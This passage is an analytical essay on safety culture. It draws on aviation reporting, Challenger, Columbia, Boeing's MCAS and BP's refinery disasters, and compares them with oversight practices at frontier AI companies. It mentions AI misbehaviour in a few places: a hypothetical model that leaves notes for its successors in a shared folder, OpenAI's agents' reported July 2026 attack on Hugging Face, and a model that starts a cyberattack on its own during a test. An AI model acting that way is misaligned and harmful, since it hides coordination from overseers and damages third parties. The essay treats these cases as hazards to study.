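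Reason rejected a blanket amnesty, partly because staff would find it unfair. He recommended deciding whom to blame with a test devised by Neil Johnston, in which investigators imagine a different person with similar training and experience in the same situation. If that person would probably have done the same thing, blaming the individual only hides what is wrong with the system. Reason thought perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts were blameless.

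British Airways found that the design of a reporting form affects what people report. In 1992 it began inviting pilots who had reported an incident to fill in a confidential questionnaire about human error. The first version listed possible causes, such as tiredness and time pressure, and asked for a yes or no to each. In 1995 the airline switched to open questions, such as how the crew had first responded and whether any information had been unclear. According to Captain Mike O'Leary, who helped to run the programme, this made more work for the analysts but brought in issues that the old form had not covered. This is one airline's account of its own scheme, but it suggests that asking open questions is a simple way to learn about hazards that a checklist would miss.

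More reports do not necessarily mean fewer accidents. Reason cites a Swedish study, mostly of injuries to individual workers, in which a new reporting scheme produced more suggestions from staff but no significant fall in the accident rate. In a follow-up, staff learned how to recognise and interpret critical incidents. Injuries then became 56% less severe, although accidents remained just as frequent.

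### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

The US space agency NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since 1976. It collects reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots and other aviation workers. NASA can't punish pilots for breaking aviation rules, unlike the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry.

Imagine a pilot who misreads a confusing chart and descends 500 feet below her assigned altitude. No other aircraft is nearby, and nothing happens. She has broken a regulation, and perhaps no one else will ever know.

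Under the rules that Reason quotes from the 1990s, a pilot who breaks a rule can protect herself by sending NASA a written report within ten days. The FAA may still find that she committed a violation, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence. The protection applies only if she broke the rule unintentionally, the incident didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and she had no violations in the previous five years.

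NASA's analysts first set aside reports about accidents, crimes or matters unrelated to safety. They code the pilot's report, telephone her to confirm that they have received it, and remove anything that could identify her, including the date, flight number and airline. After a quality check, they enter the information in a database and destroy the original. If the chart could mislead other pilots, they immediately alert the authority responsible for it. They also publish a newsletter, which had more than 100,000 readers in the 1990s, so that people who send in reports can see that their reports had an effect.

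Analysts can phone the pilot because the reports are confidential rather than anonymous. If her report were anonymous, they couldn't ask what had confused her, and managers might dismiss the report as the work of a troublemaker.

The scheme can pick up unfamiliar hazards partly because pilots only have to describe what happened, and don't need to know what kind of hazard they met. NASA's analysts can also see patterns that no single airline can. If one pilot at each of 40 airlines misreads the same chart, each airline will probably conclude that its pilot was tired, but the analysts will see 40 reports about the same chart.

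Pilots have used the ASRS, which received about 400 reports a month at first and more than 30,000 in 1995, or over 2,500 a month. In its first two decades or so, it issued some 1,700 alerts and notices, roughly 80 a year. In 1994, 65% of its alerts and notices got a response. The other 35% didn't, although somebody at NASA presumably thought those problems urgent.

These figures show that people will report their mistakes if it is safe to do so, but not how many accidents the scheme prevented or how many of the hazards it found were new. The analysts still have to decide which reports matter, so they could mark a report as having no safety content because they don't recognise the danger it describes.

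It's also debatable whether the ASRS counts in favour of strong safety cultures, because a pilot can use it just as easily whether her airline punishes honesty or rewards it. Her protection comes from a written rule and from NASA's lack of power over her. This suggests that an outside institution can do some of what people usually expect a company's culture to do.

### Strong cultures in technology firms

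None of this addresses Sørensen's finding that the benefit of a strong culture disappeared in volatile industries. *Parsing organizational culture* (Chatman, Caldwell and colleagues, 2014) tried to explain that finding by separating three things that people conflate when they call a culture strong: content (what the norms are about), consensus (how far members agree about a broad set of norms) and intensity (how forcefully they hold a particular norm).

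Their example was the chip maker Intel, where staff firmly believed in arguing with each other about ideas. Everyone was following the same norm, though a visitor who saw the arguments might have concluded that Intel had a weak culture.

In 2009, the researchers tested the idea by surveying employees of large American technology companies who had graduated from one of three West Coast business schools. Each employee sorted 54 short statements, such as "fast moving" and "being precise", into nine groups, from least to most characteristic of their company. They could put only two statements in the top group, so they couldn't rank everything highly. The more similarly colleagues sorted the statements, the higher their company scored for consensus. The company's adaptability score was based on where they put 11 of the statements.

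Chatman and her colleagues then compared 39 companies' financial results in 2012, controlling for size, mix of hardware and software, and 2009 results. Companies with more consensus performed better where adaptability was a strong norm. The table gives rough estimates, calculated from the published coefficients, of how many standard deviations better or worse a company's financial result was for each standard deviation of extra consensus. "High" and "low" mean one standard deviation above and below the average for adaptability.

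| Result in 2012 | High adaptability | Low adaptability |
|---|---|---|
| Net income | +0.65 | +0.05 |
| Revenue | +0.22 | −0.18 |
| Operating cash flow | +0.39 | −0.29 |

The contrast between the two columns was statistically significant for net income and revenue, but not for cash flow. Companies with a strong norm of adaptability but little consensus had the worst net income and revenue. The researchers suspected that staff at these companies were trying to adapt in uncoordinated ways, and saw conflict as an obstruction.

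This plausibly explains Sørensen's result. His strong-culture firms probably included some firmly committed to their routines and others firmly committed to changing them, and the two kinds would have fared very differently in a volatile industry. However, Chatman and colleagues overstate his result when they say he found weaker financial performance in volatile industries, which he did not.

Their own study has limits, most of which they acknowledge. It covers 39 companies in one industry over three years, and the people who described the cultures came from only three schools. Success might also have produced the cultures, rather than the reverse. The researchers checked whether results from 2006 to 2008 predicted the combination of consensus and adaptability, and found a significant link in only one of nine tests. This makes reverse causation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

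The study's measure of adaptability is a more serious problem for applying its findings to safety. A company scored higher if its staff described it as innovative, risk-taking and willing to experiment. It scored lower if they described it as predictable, rule-oriented or careful, and "being careful" had a stronger link with the score than any of the other ten statements. So the companies that benefited most from consensus were ones whose staff tended not to call them careful. A critic of safety cultures could reasonably cite the right-hand column of the table as evidence that a strong culture of caution slows a company down.

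The study shows that firm agreement needn't make a company rigid. But the case that a strong safety culture sharpens attention depends on organisations being both careful and adaptable, and a measure that treats these traits as opposites can't identify such organisations. The best evidence that they exist is still the fieldwork on aircraft carriers and in control rooms.

### Good records and hidden near misses

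That fieldwork has Turner's weakness in reverse, because the Berkeley group studied organisations that hadn't suffered disasters. Without a comparison, it's hard to tell whether good habits protected them or they were lucky. If 100 plants each had a 2% chance of a disaster every year, whatever their culture, about 67 would go twenty years without one. A researcher who visited one of those 67 might well hear that its staff worried constantly about failure, but wouldn't learn whether staff at the other 33 had worried just as much. Roberts concedes that the units her group studied weren't necessarily representative.

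Some writers also use the term "high-reliability organisation" in a way that makes the theory hard to refute. In 2001 the submarine USS Greeneville surfaced under a Japanese fishing vessel and killed nine people. Two of the crew had failed to question their commanding officer's actions, although doing so was part of their job. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter (2003) concluded that the submarine had gone from high to low reliability "in a matter of hours". That may be true, and if so it shows how fragile these cultures are. But if an organisation stops counting as highly reliable as soon as its people behave badly, its failures can never count as evidence against the theory.

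The political scientist Scott Sagan looked for a harder test in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He went through the records of the American command of nuclear weapons and found a long series of near misses hidden behind the official history of success. The command had looked like an ideal example of high reliability because it was disciplined, well funded and obsessed with safety, and had never had an accidental nuclear detonation or started an accidental war.

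During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. This set off alarms at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the system wrongly, so the crews heard the signal to take off instead. Believing that war had begun, pilots started moving nuclear-armed fighters down the runway before an officer stopped them.

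Almost everyone in this story acted as people in a good safety culture should. The guard treated something odd as a threat, and the pilots reacted within minutes. Much of the danger came from the safety system itself, which connected a fence in Minnesota to nuclear weapons in Wisconsin in a way nobody had intended. Vigilance doesn't help much with such a hazard and can even trigger it.

Sagan also thought that the military had learned less from such incidents than it should have, because the people who knew about them had reasons to keep them quiet. Reporting a near miss could hurt an officer's career, and secrecy rules made it easy to stay silent. This is consistent with Reason's view, since he would have expected people to hide mistakes from a superior who could punish them. But it means that an organisation's clean record is poor evidence of how well its people notice danger, particularly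 if the organisation compiled the record itself.

### Copying the practices

AI companies that want a better safety culture could copy what these organisations do. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) think AI companies have a great deal to learn from aviation and nuclear power, and recommend many of the same practices. But they warn against treating culture as a tool, which the sociologist Susan Silbey compared to installing an operating system on a computer.

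Reason wrote that managers could engineer a safety culture by building its components and putting them together, but he didn't expect this to be quick. He thought that managers could change practices much more easily than values, and that a safety culture would emerge gradually as the practices succeeded. He differs from these critics mainly over how much a company has gained once it has copied the practices.

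Kroll and colleagues think an organisation may gain very little by appointing someone to argue against the majority, as many do. In experiments, this had limited effects when the rest of the group knew that the dissent was only a procedure. A critic who lacks independence, information or influence may make decisions look scrutinised without making anything safer. They also distinguish between being allowed to raise a concern and being able to prevent the outcome. A good culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but whether the decision stands depends on whether the organisation has already decided to accept a small loss now to avoid a bigger one later.

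The technology industry has a working example. Engineers who keep large websites running often agree with management on an "error budget", the amount of downtime a service is allowed. Once a team has used up its budget, it delays new features until the service is stable again. Managers can usually override this, but doing so is deliberately difficult and they have to account for it afterwards. The arrangement works largely because engineers and managers commit to it before they know which launch it will delay.

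An error budget covers only the failures people have chosen to measure, such as downtime or lost data. If an engineer finds a problem that nobody thought to measure, such as a model leaving notes for its successors, the budget doesn't cover it, and she has to argue about delaying the launch when the date is already set.

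## The case that the weakness is commercial pressure, not too much safety

A third view is that the main weakness is commercial pressure, such as the pressure to meet a launch date. People who hold this view think that organisations which look rigid about safety usually profess a commitment to it but set it aside to protect schedule and revenue. Staff notice the hazard, at least at first, and then find reasons to carry on. Outsiders can get the impression that too much concern for safety blinded the organisation, because it had extensive safety documents and still had the accident.

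Suppose an engineer at the refinery reports that a contractor's laptop can reach the control software. Her manager agrees this is dangerous, but disconnecting the laptop would stop production for two days, so he puts it off until the summer shutdown. By summer nothing has gone wrong, and the laptop stays connected. A year later, new staff assume somebody has checked it.

### How NASA came to accept burnt seals

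The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. She described it in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven astronauts died.

A seal had failed. The shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings at each joint kept hot gas from escaping. The designers hadn't expected the gas to damage the rings at all. But after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had eaten into one of them. According to Vaughan, NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, went through the same steps each time they faced signs of trouble at the joints:

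1. Engineers find a sign of danger, such as a burnt ring.
2. They formally record that the risk has gone up.
3. They review the evidence, with tests and calculations.
4. They formally accept the risk.
5. The shuttle flies and comes home.

The safe return then became evidence at the next review. When erosion appeared again in 1984, engineers calculated how deep it could go, and tests showed that a ring with a deeper cut would still seal. From then on, any damage below that limit seemed acceptable. In 1985 gas burned through the first ring of a joint and damaged the backup. NASA responded with a formal constraint on further launches, but a manager waived it for each flight.

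The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission on the accident, objected to the reasoning in the third step. A ring had burned to a third of the depth at which it would fail, and officials had called this a safety factor of three. Feynman pointed out that the rings weren't supposed to burn at all. The erosion meant that nobody fully understood the joint, so they couldn't predict how deep the next burn would go.

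On the evening before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers argued in a conference call that cold rings might not seal. They recommended waiting until it was at least as warm as on the coldest earlier launch, about 53°F (12°C). NASA's booster managers disputed the evidence. Thiokol's managers then asked for a private break, during which they overruled their engineers. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a reversed burden of proof. Previously, people had to show that the shuttle was safe before it could fly, but now the engineers could stop the launch only by showing that it was unsafe.

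The shuttle's 24 safe flights before the Challenger disaster made that harder, although they were weak evidence of safety. If every launch had carried a 4% chance of disaster, NASA would still have had about a 38% chance of completing all 24 safely.

Vaughan had expected to find that managers broke rules to keep to the schedule. She concluded that they had mostly followed the rules, and that the people who approved the Challenger launch sincerely believed it was safe. Her findings therefore count against blaming pressure alone. The schedule had pushed people towards this belief over several years, and by 1986 they held it without much further pressure. Turner could have described the same events as a case of rigid beliefs about hazards. But pressure explains why the mistakes kept favouring a launch. His account leaves this open, because shared beliefs could in principle also drift towards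 too much caution.

NASA isn't a business, so "commercial" describes its situation only loosely. The broader term is "production pressure", which means pressure from schedules, revenue or rivalry to spend less time and fewer resources on safety.

### Columbia, and drug companies after serious errors

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the joint and set up a new safety office at its headquarters. The shuttle then completed 87 flights in a row. On 1 February 2003, Columbia broke up during re-entry, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the wing, which let in hot gas.

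The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported in August 2003, found the same pattern. The tank wasn't supposed to shed foam, but it had done so on the first shuttle flight and on more than 80% of the flights for which there were pictures. Because the shuttles kept coming home, managers came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem. During Columbia's last flight, engineers tried and failed three times to get pictures of the wing. The board observed that the engineers had to prove there was a danger before anyone would order the pictures, which might have provided that proof. Managers were also trying to meet a February 2004 deadline for a stage of the International Space Station, and NASA had sent them a screensaver that counted down to it.

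NASA had known since 1981 that falling foam was a departure from its own specifications, but had persuaded itself not to worry. At Aberfan, by contrast, the authorities had thought the tips harmless from the start. So it is only partly right to say that shared beliefs narrowed NASA's attention, and that it added O-rings to its list of dangers but then missed the foam. The board also found that NASA's safety staff lacked independence, partly because the programmes they were supposed to check paid for their work.

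The repetition suggests that lessons about a specific fault last longer than lessons about pressure, but the evidence comes from one agency flying one kind of spacecraft. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler found that serious errors turned drug companies' attention towards safety, and that it later returned to innovation.

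If drug companies are typical, a "dominant safety ethos" may be a phase that a company goes through after a serious error. The company would be cautious a month after the error but might not be three years later. The finding also offers some support to people who worry about strong safety cultures, since managers who shifted their attention towards safety shifted it away from innovation. But what managers pay attention to is only indirect evidence of what they notice. A company preoccupied with new drugs might still notice a dangerous side effect, particularly with a regulator watching.

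### Boeing's answer to Airbus

Boeing, unlike NASA, had a commercial rival. When Airbus announced a more efficient version of its A320, Boeing chose to modify its old 737 rather than design a new aircraft. This was quicker and cheaper, and it spared airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators. The modified 737's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down.

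Barkett and colleagues describe how MCAS grew from a minor system for rare situations into a more powerful one that relied on a single sensor. Staff assessed each change and found it acceptable. Boeing employees acting on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration did much of the certification work, and managers at the agency overruled its engineers who raised concerns. Faulty sensor data then set off MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed.

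Boeing was once known for its engineering. The New Republic's *Crash Course* describes Stan Sorscher, a physicist who had worked there for more than two decades and negotiated for the engineers' union. He thought financial priorities were replacing a long and proud safety culture, especially after Boeing bought its rival McDonnell Douglas in 1997. In 2002 he wrote a report, which hardly anybody read, showing that the costs of a grounded plane would far exceed the savings from outsourcing.

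If Sorscher is right, the accidents followed the weakening of a safety culture, and a stronger one might have prevented them. He was a union negotiator in a dispute with management, so he wasn't a neutral witness. Although he saw the commercial pressure clearly, he mostly feared that Boeing would lose market share and hadn't imagined a problem as crude as MCAS.

Boeing treated the new Airbus as an urgent commercial threat and chose the fastest available response. That commercial pressure made it harder for anyone to respond to warnings about the software.

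### Four mechanisms at AI companies

Barkett and colleagues argue that the same thing could be happening at frontier AI companies. They take four mechanisms from the disaster literature and look for each in AI development. The hypothetical company whose model left notes in a shared folder can illustrate all four.

- **Production pressure** makes safety work look like an obstacle. This is why the head of safety put off the fix.
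- **False assurance from prior success** treats the absence of disaster as proof of safety. The previous model also left notes, and its release went smoothly.
- **Structural secrecy** means that ordinary divisions of labour keep information from the people who need it. The engineer's report went unread, although nobody was hiding it.
- **Erosion of independent oversight** happens when checkers grow close to those they check. At this company the two have never been separate, since it writes its own safety policy, runs its own evaluations and decides whether it has passed.

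Barkett and colleagues think the last of these may be the most advanced in AI. The knowledge needed to assess a frontier model comes from building one, so outsiders fall further behind each year. AI companies also have no long-established standard to depart from, so a company's current practice may be the only standard available. A rocket engineer in 1981 could at least check a burnt O-ring against a specification.

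Barkett and colleagues argue by analogy from three well-documented disasters, including the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. They say these cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they end in failure. They also concede that their evidence about AI is consistent with companies learning and adapting under difficult conditions. They accept that AI developers know more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did, but doubt that this knowledge is enough.

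They propose to tell normalisation from learning by comparing the dates of changes in companies' safety policies with the dates of other events. The rules should loosen when a rival does something if the cause is normalisation, and change when new safety evidence arrives if the cause is learning. Anthropic's 2026 decision to make its pledge to pause depend partly on its competitors is an obvious case to test. But a rival's new model can be both a competitive threat and evidence about what such models can do, so the dates may not always show which explanation is right.

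### What departing staff described

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years, during which he led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, which Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that as far as he knew he had never met a colleague who had experience keeping aircraft, nuclear reactors or the financial system safe. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy that one person's mistake couldn't cause a disaster.

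He also objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing systems and improving the safeguards as problems appear. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he thought this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures were growing as the systems became more capable. He attributed the approach to a culture of "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise, among people who had succeeded through extreme confidence (Mint, *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*).

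Robinson attributed the mistakes OpenAI had recently disclosed, including its agents' July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, to "the speed and flexibility with which people operate" (The Straits Times, *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*). Staff who work that way would probably have scored high on adaptability in the survey by Chatman and her colleagues, where being careful counted against a company. If he is right, OpenAI needs more set procedure.

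OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam called the core of Robinson's critique substantial and correct. He thought practices that had worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, said he regretted having helped to spread the idea of iterative deployment. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" answered that it had been a massive success, and that if AI had become too dangerous to scale much further, iterative deployment was how people had found out. Brundage replied that he supports learning from experience what people can't learn any other way, but thinks the term came to excuse releasing products with flaws the company already knew about. He thinks this speeds up shipping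 without speeding up learning.

Trial and error is one of the few ways to discover a danger that nobody has imagined. A company that released nothing until it had covered every item on its list of hazards might be slow to learn what the list had left out. But that argument for early release doesn't excuse known flaws. It also gets weaker as the possible harm grows, since nobody can improve the safeguards after a disaster that can't be reversed.

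Mowshowitz thinks Robinson's remedy would have been right six months earlier but won't be enough for much more capable systems. People trained in aviation would bring strong habits of redundancy and careful planning, but also ideas about failure learned from machines that behave the same whether or not they are being tested. A supporter of Turner could reasonably worry that these people would be confident but wrong about which dangers to guard against.

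Robinson's complaint about pace was not new. Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, resigned and said that safety had taken a back seat (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, 2024). OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, replied that it was acceptable for safety work to delay releases (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024).

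In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to the team that Leike helped to lead, which worked on preventing catastrophes from advanced AI. The New Yorker reported, according to Tech Brew, that the team got only about 1% to 2%. If that is accurate, the team received between a twentieth and a tenth of what it was promised. OpenAI had set up the team to deal with a danger it had already identified, so the shortfall could have happened without anyone there overlooking a hazard.

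The evidence about Anthropic is vaguer. Mrinank Sharma, its former head of safeguards research, wrote on leaving that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself and in wider society as well as at the company. The Decoder connected his departure with Anthropic's need to raise billions of dollars and with its military work, but the passage it quoted from his farewell post mentions neither. Intelligibberish's *The People Paid to Keep AI Safe Are Quitting in Droves* (2026) reports that he also wrote that the world was in peril "not just from AI, or bioweapons". His words fit the third view, but they don't identify a warning that Anthropic overrode for money.

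As Barkett and colleagues suggest, similar accounts from many departing staff would support each other, but only to some extent, because people who leave in protest are a selected group and read each other's letters. Robinson described joining "a parade of former colleagues". Achiam's agreement is in some ways better evidence than another resignation, because it came from a colleague who wasn't quitting in protest.

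### Warnings that nobody recognised

People who think that shared beliefs narrow attention have a good reply to this. Commercial pressure explains why a manager overrides a warning he understands, but not why people fail to recognise a signal as a warning in the first place. The head of safety who delays a fix until after the launch is under pressure, but the engineer who mistook the model's notes for a bug may have had plenty of time to think about them.

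Some of the third view's cases support this reply. At Three Mile Island, according to Barkett and colleagues, operators had been trained for the anomalies they expected, and the combination they met fell outside that training. Part of the problem on the night before Challenger's launch was also that nobody had seen the full pattern. The engineers concentrated on flights with damaged rings, which had occurred in both cool and warm weather, so NASA's managers could fairly say that the link with temperature was unclear. The presidential commission later included the undamaged flights and found that they had all taken place in warmer weather. Thiokol already had those figures, but might not have plotted them even on a less urgent schedule.

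But commercial pressure can also stop people from noticing threats. When a company is always preparing for its next launch, few people have time to look for unfamiliar hazards, so it would miss some of them. It may also never run a test whose result would be inconvenient. We could distinguish the two explanations by looking at a company with time to spare. If its safety team had adequate staff and several months without a launch, and still missed the same kinds of hazard, pressure would be a poor explanation.

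### Where the three views disagree

The three views make different predictions about organisations with a strong professed commitment to safety.

| | Shared beliefs narrow attention | The right culture sharpens attention | Commercial pressure overrides a thin culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Which hazards do they miss?** | Mostly ones outside their named threats | Fewer of both kinds | Named threats as well as unnamed ones |
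| **What happens to warnings?** | Staff don't recognise them | Staff investigate them and can stop work | Staff recognise them and managers overrule them |
| **Does caution slow their answer to rivals?** | Yes, because they stick to familiar routines | Not much, if they are also adaptable | No, because caution gives way when a rival moves |

It is often hard to tell whether a company's safety policy covered a particular hazard. A policy might name cyberattacks when everyone who wrote it was thinking of criminals using the model. If the model starts an attack by itself during a test, the company can say its policy covered cyberattacks, and a critic can say the company never considered this kind. A fair assessment would look at what the company's evaluations measured before the incident, since a broad heading in a policy doesn't show that anyone had prepared for such an attack.

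What staff wrote at the time is the best guide to whether they missed a warning or their managers overruled it. A message reading "probably a bug, closing this" points to a failure of interpretation, while "agreed, but not before Thursday's launch" points to pressure. Normalisation of deviance makes the two harder to tell apart, because staff eventually stop noticing a warning that managers overrule often enough. An investigator who read only the last year of NASA's documents might have blamed people's beliefs. Reading from 1981 onwards would have shown how production pressure helped to form those beliefs.

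A slow response to a rival supports the first view only if caution caused the delay, rather than a lack of computing power or staff. A fast response doesn't necessarily support the third view, because a company that matches a rival's product within weeks may have practised working quickly with its safeguards in place, rather than dropping them as that view predicts.

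## Oil, nuclear power and public health: safety-minded organisations that missed a different threat

The three views disagree about which hazards a safety-minded organisation misses and what happens to the warnings. Accident inquiries provide evidence on both points because investigators can read the emails and audits that people wrote before they knew the outcome. The oil company BP, the Japanese power company TEPCO and the US agencies responsible for coronavirus tests all had some claim to take safety seriously, but they responded badly to threats that their safety work handled poorly.

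### Injuries and explosions

Oil companies distinguish between personal safety and process safety. Personal safety means preventing falls, vehicle accidents and other mishaps that usually hurt one worker at a time, for example by installing handrails. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and releases of dangerous material, for example by keeping pressure valves working.

US companies usually measure personal safety by the recordable injury rate, the number of injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked, which is about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. A refinery with 2,000 workers and a rate of 1.0 has about 20 injuries a year, enough to show a trend, but explosions are too rare to show one. Suppose a manager halves the number of injuries while neglected maintenance doubles the yearly chance of an explosion from 2% to 4%. The injury rate would fall to 0.5, and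 in 24 years out of 25 there would be no explosion to show that the refinery had become more dangerous.

The official rate also leaves out deaths, so a refinery can report its best ever injury rate in a year when three people die there. BP's refinery in Texas City came close to doing so in 2004.

### Texas City, 2005

On 23 March 2005, workers at the Texas City refinery were restarting a unit after maintenance. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's report, describes how they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. At one point the control system showed about 8 feet of liquid when there were 158. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and an idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15 people and injured another 180. Those killed were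 working in and around temporary trailers, the nearest of them 121 feet from the base of the stack.

BP had put real effort into safety at the refinery. Since 1997 it had run programmes in which people watched each other work and pointed out unsafe behaviour, and in 2004 participants reported 48,000 observations. After the explosion, BP appointed an outside panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, thought BP had a relatively effective system for managing personal safety but not an effective one for process safety at its five US refineries.

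Managers had received plenty of warnings:

- **August 2002:** An internal study reported "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident", because there had been more than 80 hydrocarbon leaks in 2000 and 2001.
- **March 2004:** A pipe burst and caused a fire that did $30 million of damage. Staff had found thinning pipe during maintenance, but restarted the unit without repairing it.
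- **January 2005:** Consultants who surveyed the workforce found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents".
- **15 March 2005:** A business plan warned that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months. The explosion came eight days later.

Managers responded mostly by putting more effort into personal safety. Workers told the consultants that managers were "too worried about seat belts". When auditors found serious problems across the company in 2004, the head of refining and marketing told managers to concentrate on vehicle safety and on rules for individual jobs. That July, the refinery's managers told him about their "best ever" injury rate. Executives considered intervening further at Texas City but decided against it because injuries had fallen. Meanwhile, leaks and similar incidents rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

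BP had already had a chance to learn the difference. After three incidents at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, BP engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, published an article saying that days off work were a poor measure of process safety.

Some people at the refinery also knew the theory of high-reliability organisations. In August 2004 the process safety manager gave colleagues a talk on preoccupation with failure. The refinery adopted a "just culture" policy too, but its main purpose was to make sure managers disciplined people who broke rules, so it probably had little in common with Reason's idea beyond the name. According to the March 2005 business plan, staff were not reporting all incidents because they feared the consequences.

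### Was it cost cutting?

Cost-cutting is the obvious rival explanation. Under its previous owner, Amoco, the refinery's total maintenance spending fell by 41% between 1992 and 1999. BP then aimed to cut costs by 25%. An internal review in 2002 linked the refinery's poor condition to a decade of lower maintenance spending. BP ordered another 25% budget cut for 2005, though the refinery's manager negotiated some of it back. The refinery wasn't short of income by then, having made a profit of over $1 billion in 2004.

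Cost categories determined half of the staff bonus and safety a tenth. In 2003 and 2004, the injury rate was the only safety measure used to calculate the bonus. Before that, the bonus had also depended on completing process-safety tasks. The refinery completed 95% of these tasks on time in 2002, but only 79% in 2004, after BP had removed them from the formula.

The CSB considered cost cutting an important cause. The Baker Panel did not find enough information to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety. This does little to defend BP, because the panel was instructed not to assign blame.

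Cost cutting explains why broken equipment wasn't repaired, but it doesn't fully explain why executives who had read the warnings felt reassured. The injury rate seems a better explanation for that. The two explanations are connected, though, because personal safety was cheaper. In 2004 the refinery's managers said they were choosing, where possible, to rely on people following procedures rather than on new equipment, which would take more capital. The consultants also noticed that a manager got credit for low injury rates straight away, while the results of skipped maintenance might appear on "someone else's watch". Financial pressure therefore helped determine what kind of safety BP valued.

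On balance, Texas City supports the view that commercial pressure overrides a thin culture. Many people recognised the danger, but the organisation didn't spend enough to deal with it. Narrow beliefs also mattered. A safety review of the unit had concluded that overfilling the tower was not a credible scenario. Yet in the previous five years, operators had filled the tower beyond the range of its gauge in more than three-quarters of start-ups, and had not reported it. Those years look much like Turner's incubation period.

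The federal agency that regulates workplace safety had the same blind spot. It concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates, so the low injury rate that reassured BP also made an inspection less likely. The industry also did not learn a lasting lesson from Texas City. The CSB's *Investigation Digest* (2025) mentions Texas City's relevance to a later fatal release of naphtha, a flammable liquid, at the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio. Toledo was one of the five refineries that the Baker Panel had studied.

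### Deepwater Horizon, 2010

Tony Hayward became BP's chief executive in 2007 and promised to concentrate on safe and reliable operations. On 20 April 2010, managers from BP and Transocean visited Transocean's Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to make someone miss a day's work. That evening the well blew out, killing 11 people and causing an enormous oil spill.

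The clearest signal had come a few hours earlier. The crew had pumped cement into the bottom of the well to seal it, and tested the seal by lowering the pressure inside. The pressure should have stayed low if the cement had held, but it kept rising in the drill pipe. The crew then checked a second, narrower pipe, saw no flow, and decided that the test had succeeded. They attributed the pressure in the drill pipe to a "bladder effect", in which heavy fluid above was supposedly pressing on the fluid below. Investigators later found no good reason to believe in this effect.

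Another Transocean rig had a near miss in the North Sea in December 2009, when gas and oil entered a well after the crew had completed a similar test and stopped expecting trouble. Transocean prepared a presentation about it, but the lesson did not reach the crew of the Deepwater Horizon.

The well was about six weeks behind schedule and far over budget, so cost is again the main rival explanation. President Obama's commission on the disaster noted that many of the companies' risky decisions had saved them "significant time (and money)", according to ABC13's *Commission releases key findings of BP oil spill investigation*. It did not say that they had knowingly traded safety for savings. Morrison's *Blame to go around* reports that one of the commission's co-chairs thought the disaster probably wouldn't have happened if the companies had had "an unrelenting commitment to safety first".

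The commission was at least as critical of the industry as of BP. According to Rusch's *Deepwater Horizon Commission Issues Report*, one of its main conclusions was that mistakes by BP, Transocean and the cement contractor Halliburton cast doubt on the safety culture of the entire industry. In a passage quoted by Network Rail, the commission also said that spending on safety had not kept up with the rapid move into deep water, and that high profits and the absence of major crises had created a "false sense of security". The commission's *Safety is not proprietary* called on the industry to transform its safety culture.

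Deepwater Horizon fits the first view less well than it might seem. A blowout is the best-known danger in drilling, so nobody had left it off a list of hazards. The crew ran a test for it and misread the result. Better equipment might not have helped, since people would still have had to interpret the readings. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) similarly warned that the choice and use of technology would always depend on human decisions.

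The disaster did show that injury rates could still mislead people after Texas City. Eleven people died on Transocean's rig in 2010, nine of them its own employees. Yet in 2011 the company told its shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety, judged by its overall injury figures and its measure of potential severity. It awarded its executives safety bonuses, which they gave to charity after a public outcry.

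### TEPCO and the 2008 tsunami estimate

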